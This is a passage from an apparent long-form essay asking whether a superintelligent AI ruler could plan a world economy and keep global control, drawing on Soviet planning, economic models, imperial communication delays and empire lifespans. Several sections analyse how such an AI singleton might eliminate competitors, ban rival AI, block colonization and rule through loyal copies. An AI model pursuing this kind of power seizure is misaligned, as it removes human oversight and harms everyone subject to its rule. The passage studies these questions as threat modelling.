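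None of these theorems is about central planning. A proof sketched as future work would show that no algorithm could tell, for every possible economy, whether some allocation of resources would achieve a given target. It would describe economies that imitate arbitrary computer programs, since no algorithm can predict in every case whether a program will finish. This result would not rule out an algorithm that succeeds in the one economy that actually exists, and it would give no reason to think that a market would do better in the cases where an algorithm fails.

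The arguments against central planning do not apply to an omniscient planner, such as a god, who knows everything that people value and can foresee the future. They would apply to a superintelligence, because it would be an algorithm running on physical machines, and the planned theorem covers such algorithms.

### The Soviet record

The Soviet Union tried central planning on the largest scale. According to Maltsev, the government set 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and more than 90 million work quotas for 110 million employees. The hard part was knowing what each price should be, not finding the time to set it. If officials worked 2,000 hours a year, 11,000 of them could spend an hour on every price. Near the end of Soviet rule, official statistics showed that 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from the state shops. Maltsev was a fierce opponent of socialism, but these shortages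 are not in dispute.

Planning did achieve some of what Soviet leaders most wanted. Steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to about 18 million in 1940, though the forced collectivization of farms in the same period led to a famine that killed millions. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. Kowalik notes that in 1943 Lange described the Soviet system as a war economy that served two political goals, rapid industrialization and preparation for war. A government can pursue a few goals like these by giving them first claim on resources, without knowing much about what its citizens would rather have.

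The shortages are only partly evidence that planners lacked knowledge. Samothrakis reports that Soviet officials considered planning based on consumer demand "bourgeois" and never allowed it, so they neglected consumers partly by choice. Incentives were also poor. Maltsev explains that the state set an enterprise's planned profit as a percentage of its costs. At 10%, a factory would earn 20 if it spent 200 on a job, but only 10 if it did the same job for 100. Better information about costs would not have helped much while the rules rewarded waste.

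Whatever the mix of causes, the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for about seven decades and built an arsenal that could have destroyed the United States, even though Soviet citizens had to queue for soap.

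## Whether AI could give a planner that knowledge

Hayek wrote about planners who relied on paper reports from people they would never meet. A planner with sensors, cameras and AI could learn much of what those reports left out. Whether that would be enough depends on which part of the knowledge problem AI solves, and on what the planner is trying to achieve.

### A model of local and central ownership

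Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens two of the reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot. It turns tacit knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, for example by learning from transcripts how skilled workers deal with customers. It also lets headquarters use far more data than its managers could read.

Their model has a headquarters and local managers, each with one asset, such as a café. A manager can put effort into things that no contract specifies, such as finding out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. She has more reason to do so if she owns the café, because she can bargain for a larger share of the profit when she could run it without headquarters. If headquarters owns the cafés instead, it makes more effort itself and can coordinate their decisions.

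Suppose first that only the manager can have the local knowledge, and that a café is useless without it. Owning the cafés then gives headquarters nothing that it can use without the managers. Its own effort stays the same, while theirs falls, so it is better for the managers to own the cafés. This is Hayek's conclusion. But if AI lets headquarters acquire the knowledge along with the café, the better arrangement depends on four quantities:

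- *N* is the number of managers, each with one asset.
- *K* is the number of assets that headquarters can keep track of.
- *λ* is how many times more productive extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the assets. It is at least 1.
- *α* is the share of a manager's productivity that remains when she works without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

If the managers are all alike, central ownership produces more in total whenever

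λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.5, coordination has to make effort about 15 times as productive if headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés. The threshold falls to about 3 if headquarters can track 50, and to about 1.5 if it can track all 100.

Central ownership can still do better when *λ* is below the threshold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The comparison also leaves out mixed arrangements. For example, a headquarters that could keep track of ten cafés might buy only ten.

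The result is more favourable to a world planner than the café example suggests. If AI lets headquarters keep track of every asset, *K* equals *N*, and as the economy grows the threshold approaches 1 + *α*, which is never more than 2. *α* matters only because managers need a reason to work hard. Copies of one AI that shared its goals would not need that incentive, so any gain from coordination would be enough.

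The weak point is *λ*, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate. They assume that it stays the same however many assets headquarters coordinates, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Two cafés in one city may gain a lot from a common supplier, but a café in Ohio and a fishing boat in Peru probably gain very little from a common owner. If *λ* falls as the assets become less alike, central ownership could stop being worthwhile before it covers the world, even with unlimited computing power.

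### Evidence from American shops

Some companies moved local decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake, and hand out free samples, and whether to call in extra staff. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown more than others.

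These figures show that computers and large firms have spread together, but concentration has other causes too. Private equity funds, for instance, have bought many small businesses and merged them. Mrs. Fields and Walmart still bought flour, fuel and labour at market prices, and their customers could go elsewhere.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, considers the surrounding market essential to planning inside a firm. One of his examples is General Motors, which set up elaborate central controls in the 1920s and discovered in the downturn of 1924 that it had no reliable data on the sales of its own cars. It had to start collecting reports from dealers and buying figures on new registrations. Davidson takes this as evidence that a firm's planning depends on information from outside. But General Motors lacked a count of cars sold, which a modern company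 gets automatically, so the example supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig at least as well.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do expect some decisions to stay local. People may remain better at reading a customer's face, AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, and some tastes are too unusual to predict. Messages also take time to travel. More machines create more situations that nobody foresaw, so planners may have to keep improving just to keep up. Laws on competition and privacy can prevent centralization, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. A world ruler could also repeal the competition and privacy laws.

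### Wants that form in the act of choosing

Davidson's main objection is that much of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until someone has to make a choice. He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. If someone simply asked you what you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water, you probably couldn't answer. You find out at an airport where you can buy a can for $1.99 or fill your bottle at a fountain for free, or at a café after a five-mile walk on a hot day.

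This is a good objection to a planner who wants to draw up a complete list of preferences in advance, but a shop doesn't have such a list either. Suppose that 10,000 people walk past the café, and each independently has a 30% chance of buying a can. Nobody can predict what any one of them will do, but the café has about a 97% chance of selling between 2,900 and 3,100 cans. The planner's estimate can be badly wrong when many people change their minds together, because of a heatwave or a new fashion. AI can forecast the heatwave, as Davidson accepts, but a new fashion is much harder to forecast.

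*AI won’t fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay that replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, also objects that data can miss the cues behind a person's judgement. In its example, a bank manager senses that something is wrong when a borrower asks for more time to repay a loan, but she can't list the cues she noticed. A planner could train an AI on recordings of such meetings, but somebody would first have to decide what to record, and might leave out the handshake or the pauses. The essay acknowledges that people once said similar things about driving, which machines now do well, but argues that a road is much less ambiguous than a conversation. That is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit. An AI that conducted the meetings itself could also learn which questions to ask.

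In Project Syndicate in 2023, the economist Daron Acemoglu called the hope that AI will make socialism work a "superficial critique of Hayek". In his view, Hayek was concerned with how an economy adapts and creates new information, as well as how it processes what people already know. Heng-Fu Zou similarly accepts that AI strengthens the case for some forms of planning, such as logistics, but does not accept that it refutes Hayek.

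### Other people's AI

AI might also make the economy harder to plan. Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) concedes that today's computers could perhaps run a small economy of the year 1800. It argues that a modern economy is different because firms and individuals use AI too, and a planner has to anticipate what all those systems will do. As AI improves, the planner becomes more capable, but the economy also becomes more complex. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) repeats the argument and predicts that millions of AI agents will buy and sell.

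In terms of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, AI would raise *N* as well as *K*. If *N* rises from 100 to 1,000 and *K* from 10 to 100, the threshold for central ownership stays at about 15.

The argument rests on the explicit assumption that no AI will be far ahead of the others. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage would be far ahead by definition. It could also forbid others from running powerful AI, which would make the economy simpler, though probably poorer. Its own copies would still add complexity, but unlike competitors, they would have no reason to hide their plans from it. So the argument is strong against a government that tries to plan an economy full of private AI, but much weaker against a singleton.

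### A simulated planner

In a rare attempt to test the question directly, Fernández Salguero simulated a computerized planner and a market, and the planner scored better. Each simulated economy had 150 industries, 140 firms, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner's information about demand had an average error of about 3%. It calculated how much every industry had to produce and gave priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjusted output over ten rounds while prices rose for scarce goods and fell for plentiful ones. A third system was a market with steadier prices and larger emergency supplies. A separate program scored all three on eleven kinds of harm, using 25 different sets of weights.

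| | Planner | Market | Market with extra stabilizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm in the ten main economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average harm in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand left unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner won in every economy and with every set of weights. Fernández Salguero also searched for combinations of shocks, such as cyberattacks and corruption, that would make the planner lose to the third system. The search found none, though it took only 18 steps for each type of economy.

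As Fernández Salguero explains, the design favoured the planner. Many industries started with no firms, and firms could not enter them. The program fixed the planner's score for rights violations at zero. The regions made no decisions of their own, although the title refers to a test of "polycentric" planning, in which several centres share authority. The fuel crisis was not based on historical data.

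The simulation's most serious flaw as a test of the knowledge problem is that it gave the planner the true production methods and capacities of every industry, along with a slightly blurred average of hidden local information. Hayek argued that planners can't get this kind of information, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether AI could collect it. It does confirm that calculation is no longer the obstacle, since an ordinary computer solved the basic production equations for 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second.

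### Whether one planner can make discoveries

A planner that knew everything about the present economy would still need new products and methods. In 1979 Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman, although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

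The example counts against planners who rely on surveys. But Morita was himself a boss who overruled his colleagues, and a central planner could also act on a hunch and see what sold.

Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that AI cannot take the entrepreneur's place at all. On this view, an AI can only look for ways to reach goals that come from its developers, data or users, whereas an entrepreneur sets new goals. But Martinelli's examples of new goals include buying gold before a wave of inflation and importing copper, which Martinelli calls "proxy goals to make profit". An AI with a fixed final goal can set itself proxy goals too. Martinelli also assumes that AGI is impossible in principle, which rules out the superintelligent planner from the start.

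A better argument for markets is that rejected inventors can try other investors, which matters because success is hard to predict. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks some predictions, including many about culture and politics, will stay uncertain however good AI becomes. That uncertainty limits entrepreneurs as much as planners, but a market lets many people back different ideas.

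Suppose any one investor has a 20% chance of backing a good but strange idea. If the inventor can approach ten investors who judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the ten are copies of one AI that reason in the same way from the same information, they all give the same answer, so the chance stays at 20% however many copies the inventor approaches.

A ruler that understood this danger could create variety itself. The crudest method is to fund some rejected ideas at random. If it funds one in ten, the strange idea's chance rises only to 28%, and most of the money goes to ideas that were rightly rejected. A better method is to build evaluators that differ, perhaps by training them on different data or giving them different measures of success. Google DeepMind did something similar with AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game *StarCraft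 II*. Within a single project, it trained a league of agents with different strategies against one another.

Large companies are usually bad at developing new products because their managers protect existing ones, and an employee who starts a venture inside the company can't own much of it. Copies of an AI with shared goals would have neither problem. They could also share records of failed experiments, which competing firms often repeat unknowingly. But many good ideas look bad for years, so a ruler would have to let some of its agents keep working on projects it thought were mistaken.

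It is unclear how much independence the ruler could safely allow its evaluators. Evaluators too similar to the ruler will have the same blind spots, but those different enough to notice its mistakes may also start to disagree about its goals. A cautious ruler might prefer to keep them similar and accept slower discovery. This would be a serious disadvantage if it had competitors, but a ruler that had already eliminated them could stay in power with a stagnant economy, unless it met a danger that none of its evaluators had thought of.

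### An outside test

New ideas are useful only if something separates the good ones from the bad. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* starts, as Coase did, from the fact that firms in a market plan their own work. This planning is fast, but it can err in the same direction for a long time. Bankruptcy is a slow and wasteful test that gives a single pass or fail for millions of decisions, but the result doesn't depend on the company's opinion of itself. Branwen therefore thinks fast planners need a slow outside test to keep their errors in check.

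A planner may not need the test very often. One of Branwen's own comparisons is with evolution, which shaped the human brain by eliminating worse designs over millions of years. A person with that brain can plan successfully for a lifetime without further help from evolution.

A firm that owned the whole economy could not lose customers to a better firm. Its planner would still discover some mistakes, because bridges can collapse and harvests can fail whatever the planner believes. But the planner could not see how well someone else would have done with the same resources. The planner could imitate competition by giving two divisions different methods and moving resources to the more successful one, but would have to choose the measure of success. If that measure was wrong, the planner would reward the wrong division.

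Real markets don't apply the test very well either. Branwen points out that the best companies rarely take over one industry after another, because a company can't copy itself. A new division may lack whatever made its parent successful, and large differences in efficiency between firms persist for years. Patel observes in *What fully automated firms will look like* that a company made of software could copy its best teams exactly. Competition inside one giant organization might then improve its methods faster than bankruptcy improves companies today, as long as the organization measured the right thing.

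### How the ruler's goal changes what it must know

Martinelli's argument for entrepreneurs applies only if the aim is to satisfy everyone's own preferences. The planner must then give each person the exact car, or whatever else, they would have chosen in a free market, rather than just provide 500 suitable cars for a town of 1,000 people.

A ruler who does not aim to satisfy people's wants can do without most of this knowledge. Stalin had enough information to extract as much grain as possible, and he used it for that. Acemoglu notes that the resulting famine, which killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, was not caused by a failure to calculate the right allocation. An AI indifferent to human wants would likewise not need to know what people would pay for sparkling water.

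A ruler might have to know a few things about the people it governed. If it depended on human workers, it would need to know what they would work for and what would make them rebel. If it wanted to keep people alive, it would need to know how much food and water they required. A ruler that only wanted them to survive could supply plenty of water and ignore the waste. This is one reply to the objection that even water has no fixed value, because people give up some of it for other things.

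A ruler that was indifferent to people would still face Mises's problem of how to choose between uses of capital. Even if it wanted only computing power, it would have to decide whether to put copper into power lines or data centres. Murray Rothbard, an economist of Mises's school whom Davidson follows, argued that a firm can value its own capital goods only if an outside market for them exists. He concluded that if one big firm owned everything, it could not calculate at all, and "complete economic chaos would prevail".

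A small example shows that this claim is too strong. Suppose the ruler has 100 units of electricity and 80 of copper. A fast data centre uses two units of electricity and one of copper, and provides three units of computing. A frugal one uses one unit of each and provides two units of computing. The best plan is to build 20 fast centres and 60 frugal ones, which gives 180 units of computing. One more unit of either electricity or copper would raise the total to 181, so each is worth one unit of computing.

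The ruler can use these values as internal prices. If an engineer proposes a mine that would use five units of electricity to produce eight of copper, the mine is worth 8 − 5 = 3 units of computing. Recalculating the best plan with the mine confirms this, giving 183. The prices come from Kantorovich's method of planning, without anyone buying or selling anything. The local copies of an AI could use them to judge their own projects without asking the centre about each one.

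Internal prices work here because the ruler has one measurable goal and knows what each kind of data centre can do. If it had several goals, it would have to decide how much of one to give up for another, but it would need to consult only its own preferences, not those of billions of other people. It would still need accurate, up-to-date facts about its mines, machines and power stations, and it could not learn from internal prices about a better design that nobody had invented yet.

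## Communication delay and rule over distance

Communication delay limits a ruler's control even when every report is accurate and every subordinate is loyal, because information helps only if it arrives in time. Before the telegraph, detailed news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. A report of a revolt was therefore out of date when the ruler read it, and the revolt kept changing while the reply travelled back.

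Suppose 100 people rebel in a distant province and their number doubles every week. The report takes four weeks to reach the capital, and the ruler's order takes four weeks to return. By then the revolt has doubled eight times and is 2^8 = 256 times as large. If the ruler orders 500 soldiers to attack, five for every rebel in the report, they will face 25,600 rebels.

The ruler can try to allow for the delay by guessing how fast the revolt will grow. But if it doubles every two weeks instead of every week, there will be only 1,600 rebels instead of 25,600, and a ruler who prepared for the larger number will have taken more troops than necessary from other provinces. Many disturbances also die out on their own. A distant ruler will therefore often send too few troops or too many.

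The ruler can instead let a governor act without asking. A governor with 1,000 soldiers who attacks after one week faces only 200 rebels. But a governor with enough soldiers to put down a revolt may also have enough to start one, so delegating replaces the delay with a principal-agent problem.

If an exchange of messages takes time *T* and a revolt doubles in size every *d*, the revolt will be 2^(*T*/*d*) times as large when the ruler's order arrives. For a revolt that doubles every week, cutting the exchange from eight weeks to four reduces the growth from 256-fold to 16-fold. With an exchange of one day, the revolt grows by only 10%. Once messages travel much faster than events develop, further speed helps the ruler very little.

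### From Roman couriers to the telegraph

The best estimates for Rome come from ORBIS, a computer model of travel in the empire around 200 CE, which links about 750 sites by road, river and sea. Scheidel (2013), in *The shape of the Roman world*, assumes that government couriers covered 67 kilometres a day by road. The legions on the Rhine were 40 to 56 days' march from Rome at 30 kilometres a day, so a courier would have needed about 18 to 25 days to reach them. The legions in Asia were 16 to 19 weeks' march away, or seven to nine weeks for a courier travelling only by road.

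The Mongols' relay post was much faster, because riders changed horses at stations roughly 25 miles apart. Marco Polo wrote that urgent messengers covered 200 miles (320 kilometres) or more in a day, which was probably their maximum rather than their usual pace. At that speed, a message could cross 6,000 kilometres of steppe in 19 days.

The couriers of Philip II of Spain (r. 1556–1598) could cover up to 185 kilometres a day, according to Macpherson's (2000) review of Geoffrey Parker's *The Grand Strategy of Philip II*. At best, a message could travel the roughly 1,600 kilometres from Madrid to Brussels in nine days. News from overseas was slower and less predictable. Letters from Manila had to wait for a ship across the Pacific and then another across the Atlantic, so a governor there could wait two years for an answer.

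In the 1830s, a letter from Britain to India could take six months by sailing ship. By the 1850s, steamships and a land crossing through Egypt had cut the journey to about six weeks. The telegraph was unreliable at first. According to *The British And The Electric Telegraph In India Part 3*, only a quarter of the undersea cable laid worldwide by 1862 worked, and telegrams on the Karachi–London line, opened in 1865, could take months to cross the Ottoman Empire and Europe. After a cable through the Red Sea opened in 1870, a telegram could reach Bombay in about five hours.

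| Route | Time for a report and a reply |
|---|---|
| Rhine legions to Rome, about 200 CE | 5 to 7 weeks |
| 6,000 km by Mongol relay post, 13th century | 5 weeks at full speed |
| Brussels to Madrid under Philip II | 2½ weeks at full speed |
| Manila to Madrid under Philip II | Up to 2 years |
| Amur river to St Petersburg, 1850 | At least 5 months |
| Burma to London, 1852 | About 4 months |
| Bombay to London by telegraph, 1870s | Less than a day |

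Caslon Analytics' *Communications Revolutions* points out that on most routes, three decades of earlier improvements saved more days than the telegraph did. On the India route, for example, steam saved more than four months each way and the telegraph only about six weeks. But the last six weeks mattered more for control. If a revolt doubles in size every week, a ruler who needs twelve weeks to send a message and get a reply is almost as helpless as one who needs a year, while a ruler who needs a day can respond while the news is still accurate.

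### Governors who acted alone

Philip II of Spain tried both delegating and controlling distant operations himself, and both went badly. Macpherson recounts that Philip gave the Duke of Alba the task of removing Queen Elizabeth of England, but Alba disagreed with the policy and sabotaged it. For the Armada of 1588, Philip kept control himself, giving his commanders detailed instructions, little freedom to depart from them and no contingency plan. The fleet's commander misunderstood some of the instructions, misjudged what communication would be possible at sea, and never managed to join the Spanish army waiting in the Netherlands. Parker puts more weight on English ships and bad weather, so delay was only part of the reason for the defeat.

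Even with fast couriers, Philip could be misinformed or slow to act. In 1566, fewer than a thousand Protestants wrecked about 400 churches in the Netherlands. According to HistoryNet, his regent there told him that more than 200,000 people were in arms, and after the news a fever kept him from all important business for two weeks. Philip also insisted on deciding too many things himself, so papers piled up on his desk however quickly they had arrived.

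Nicholas Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of conquests and annexations by great powers, describes officers who started wars on their own initiative. The British government had virtually no knowledge of, or control over, the conquest of Sind in 1843, which brought nearly two million people under British rule. In 1850 the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin for Russia without permission from St Petersburg. Two years later a British commodore set off a war in Burma that ended in the conquest of its southern half. Shortly before the Zulu War of 1879, Michael Hicks Beach, the British colonial secretary, complained about his representative in southern Africa: "I cannot really control him without a telegraph."

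To find out how much the telegraph changed this, Anderson collected every successful case since 1816 in which a great power took inhabited or claimed territory by force or pressure. For 251 of them, the records showed whether leaders in the capital had authorized the action in advance. The leaders had not done so in 55 of those 251 cases (22%).

| | Cases | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 131 | 10 (8%) |
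| No telegraph station | 120 | 45 (38%) |

The telegraph spread over time and reached nearby places first, so the raw difference could reflect the date or the distance. Anderson controlled for both, and for factors such as the conquering state's power and institutions, and still found that a telegraph station lowered the chance of an unauthorized conquest by 23 percentage points. Distance in kilometres had no measurable effect after controlling for the other factors. This fits the idea that rulers lost control because messages were slow, and that distance mattered mainly because it slowed them.

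However, the data have a large gap because they leave out failed conquests, including those that an officer began and the capital then disowned. Telegraph companies also didn't choose station sites at random, and a capital may have watched its officers more closely in places important enough to have a station. The true effect could therefore be smaller than 23 points.

When an officer conquers land without orders, the ruler has lost control of the officer, but the empire grows and the ruler may be closer to dominating the world. Leaders often kept the land because the resources needed to take it had already been spent and giving it up would have looked weak. They were more careful when the territory might bring them into conflict with another strong state. Only 9% of these risky acquisitions were unauthorized, compared with 32% of the rest.

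Officers continued to disobey their capitals after the telegraph arrived. A capital still depended on its officers for news, and an officer could ignore an order that arrived in time. Thomas Bugeaud, a French general in Algeria, advised burning instructions to avoid the temptation of reading them. The last unauthorized conquest by a great power in Anderson's data began in 1931, when the Japanese army invaded Manchuria. Manchuria was well connected to Tokyo, but the officers did not accept the civilian government's authority. Anderson also cites work by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee which suggests that soldiers may have acted without orders from their civilian superiors in about one in five attempted conquests since 1950. Most of the known examples involve weaker states.

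### Whether faster messages kept empires together

Faster messages did not prevent empires from breaking up. India became independent in 1947, 77 years after the Red Sea cable opened. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Portugal lost almost all their colonies in the three decades after 1945, when they had telephones and radio as well as telegraphs. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although officials in Moscow could telephone every republic.

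The telegraph helped rulers in some crises. Caslon Analytics, drawing on a history of the Atlantic cable, notes that early news about the Indian rebellion of 1857–58 let Britain drop a plan to move troops from Canada. But opponents of empire could also send telegrams and print the news. A government that hears immediately about a mass independence movement may still have no affordable way to stop it.

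Roman emperors held a vast territory for centuries even though messages took weeks or months to arrive, so slow communication does not make such rule impossible. It may, however, have influenced where the empire split. Scheidel finds that the border of 395 CE between the western and eastern halves ran almost exactly midway, in marching time, between Milan and Constantinople. A similar calculation using message times places the main towns near the border in the half they belonged to. The breakaway Gallic Empire of the 260s and 270s covered roughly the area that was closer to its capital on the Rhine than to Milan.

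The four large prefectures into which emperors divided the empire in the fourth century did not follow such lines, and none became a separate state, so the other borders are less likely to be a coincidence. But Scheidel's model mostly measures how long armies took to march, which depends on how hard it was to send troops as well as on how fast news travelled. The frontier commanders who fought for the throne needed troops close enough to reach Italy, and faster couriers would not have stopped them.

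### Today's delay and fast minds

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and no two places on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. A signal sent by fibre to the far side of the world therefore takes at least about 0.1 seconds, and a report and reply take at least about 0.2 seconds. Real cables take detours and need equipment that adds a little more delay. A revolt that doubles weekly grows by about one part in four million in 0.2 seconds.

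Faster communication also shortens the long negotiations that efficient planning may require. The auction for a billion buyers in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* needs up to 12,000 rounds. That many rounds would take more than 1,800 years at eight weeks each, but could take 40 minutes at 0.2 seconds each if the buyers replied at once.

A sceptic could answer that distance will become a problem again if the ruler thinks much faster than people do. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a delay of 0.1 seconds would feel like 17 minutes. At a million times human speed, it would feel like 28 hours, about as long as a Roman courier took to ride 80 kilometres. The delay would feel like the four weeks in the opening example only at about 24 million times human speed.

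Present models are much slower than this. The fastest produce a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and many are far slower. A person speaking produces about three tokens a second, so a model that writes 2,000 is roughly 600 times as fast and writes about as much in 0.1 seconds as a person says in a minute. Future hardware could make models far faster.

A better reply is that the growth of a revolt, 2^(*T*/*d*), doesn't depend on how fast the ruler thinks. People still need days to organize a rebellion, and a turbine that takes a month to make still takes a month. Thinking faster gives the ruler more time to consider each event. At 10,000 times human speed, it would have about 190 years of thought between weekly doublings. The wait may feel long to such a mind, but almost nothing in the outside world will have changed.

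The sceptic's point is stronger if the threat is also software. But even the Slammer worm of 2003, one of the fastest-spreading computer worms ever, doubled about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, so it would have grown by less than 2% in the 0.2 seconds it takes to exchange messages across the world. To grow 256-fold in that time, a threat would have to double every 25 milliseconds. A rival AI might conceivably grow about that fast inside a data centre. The ruler would then need local defences that could act without asking, much as an emperor needed governors.

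Fast minds would also find long-distance discussion slow. If two copies on opposite sides of the Earth thought a million times as fast as people, a conversation of 100 exchanges would take 20 seconds but feel to them like 231 days. Copies that had to confer constantly could work in the same building, where a message takes less than a millionth of a second.

### Mars and the stars

Light takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. A ruler on Earth could therefore send a message to Mars and get a reply in 6 to 44 minutes, far faster than London could exchange messages with Bombay in the 1870s. A revolt that doubled weekly would grow by at most 0.3% in that time. The auction with 12,000 rounds would take between seven weeks and a year. Mars would therefore probably need to run its own economy, but political orders could still reach it. Sending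 soldiers or machines to enforce those orders would take months.

The nearest star after the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away, so a report to Earth and the reply would together take about eight and a half years. Even a revolt that doubled in size once a year would be more than 350 times as large by the time the reply arrived. A ship sent from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to bring help. Nobody on Earth could direct events there as they happened unless signals could travel faster than light.

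If colonies around other stars became independent, the ruler of Earth would no longer be a singleton, because the colonies would answer to nobody and might one day threaten that ruler. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, but only if they were too far apart ever to affect one another, and colonies around neighbouring stars would be close enough to affect Earth.

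A ruler that lost control of a distant colony would no longer be a singleton, but its control of Earth would be no weaker. A free colony four light years away would be little comfort to people who fear a permanent dictatorship on Earth, unless they could reach it. A ruler determined to remain a singleton could also forbid anyone to leave. It would have to stop every ship capable of founding a colony for as long as it wanted to rule, but it could do so from near Earth, where communication delays are short.

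### Delegates who need few orders

Another option is to send delegates who want exactly what the ruler wants. Because of the delay, officers know more than the ruler does, but as Anderson explains, they defy the ruler only if they also want something different. A delegate with the ruler's goals can respond to local news at once and do what the ruler would have done with the same information. In the opening example, the ruler could safely give such a governor either 1,000 or 100,000 soldiers.

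Bostrom's definition of a singleton can count the followers of a moral code as one agency, and it also covers cultures that arrive at the same basic values separately. Colonies around different stars could therefore form one singleton even if none of them gave orders to the others. Distance matters less under this definition, but "control" then means something very different from an emperor's rule.

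Shared goals would not solve every problem caused by delay. Anderson attributes much of the disagreement between capitals and their officers to differences in what each could see. An officer on the frontier faced a nearby threat and wanted to act quickly, while ministers worried about relations with other great powers. After the conquest of Sind, the governor-general of India told Queen Victoria that in India, unlike Europe, Britain had to remain supreme to survive. Two copies of one AI could disagree in the same way if one had seen only the frontier and the other had only read reports.

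Standing rules can deal with many such cases in advance. For example, the ruler might let each delegate defend its own territory but forbid it to attack a neighbour without permission. Rules work less well for situations nobody foresaw, which become more likely the longer a delegate has to act alone. The safety of sending copies to another star would therefore depend on whether they kept the same goals over decades of separate experience, since a ruler on Earth would learn of any change more than four years late.

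## Why large empires broke apart

Persia, Rome, the Caliphate, the Mongols and Britain each ruled a large part of the world known to them, and all those empires are gone. Sceptics take this as evidence that nobody could hold the whole world for long. The strength of that evidence depends on how long empires usually lasted, what ended them, and whether the same causes would threaten a non-human ruler.

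### How long empires lasted

In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera (1997) used historical atlases to measure the areas of large polities (politically organized units of any kind) over five thousand years. He defined a polity's duration as the time it spent above half of its largest stable size. For the 78 major polities that had run their full course, the median duration was 130 years, and only 16 lasted 300 years or more.

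Taagepera found no link between the size of empires and how long they lasted, whereas the sceptic's claim that control gets harder with size implies that the largest should have fallen soonest. The median duration stayed the same for five millennia while the largest empires kept growing. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, a 2024 book chapter that updates the data, reports that the largest empires spent about 180 years above half their maximum size, or 100 years when lesser states are included. Like Canbäck's data on firms, these figures could hide a real limit. Rulers who found distant land too hard to hold may have stopped expanding, so the empires that became huge may have been unusually easy to govern.

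Empires that grew slowly tended to last a little longer. If *R* is the number of years a polity took to grow from 20% to 80% of its maximum, its duration was roughly 25√*R* years. By this formula, an empire that took a century to grow would last about 250 years, one that took 20 years would last about 112, and one that took a single year would last about 25. But the correlation is weak, and Taagepera considers most of the growth times of 20 years or less doubtful, so the data can't support a forecast about a sudden takeover.

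The data also leave out polities that still exist, such as Russia, which makes the typical duration look shorter than it is. Some entries may be wrong too. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* questions the claim that a Median empire reached the Indus in 600 BCE, which its author had never encountered in five years of reading about ancient Persia.

Taagepera also tracked territories rather than rulers, so he counted Russia as one polity under both Nicholas II and Lenin. His figures therefore probably overstate how long a single agent, at least a human one, could stay in power.

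### Whether states become fragile with age

Samuel Arbesman used Taagepera's earlier data in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), which covers 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. He found that their lifespans followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. In such a distribution, the risk of collapse is the same at every age. The chance that an empire lasts at least another *t* years is

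P = e^(−t/220),

whether it is 20 years old or 200. About a fifth of the surviving empires end in each half-century.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, found instead that the risk of a premodern state ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The study applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, to 324 states. A second database, with 291 polities, showed the same pattern, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). This only partly resembles human ageing, because a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years and doesn't level off after the early decades of adult life, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

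In Arbesman's data a new empire is in as much danger as an old one, while in Scheffer's it is safer. A larger study, *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025), supports Arbesman. It examined 168 empires, with a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210, and found that the lifespans fitted an exponential distribution well, which implies a constant risk of collapse. But this doesn't refute Scheffer, because the test could detect only clear departures from an exponential curve, and a risk that rises for a while and then stays flat may depart from it too little to be detected.

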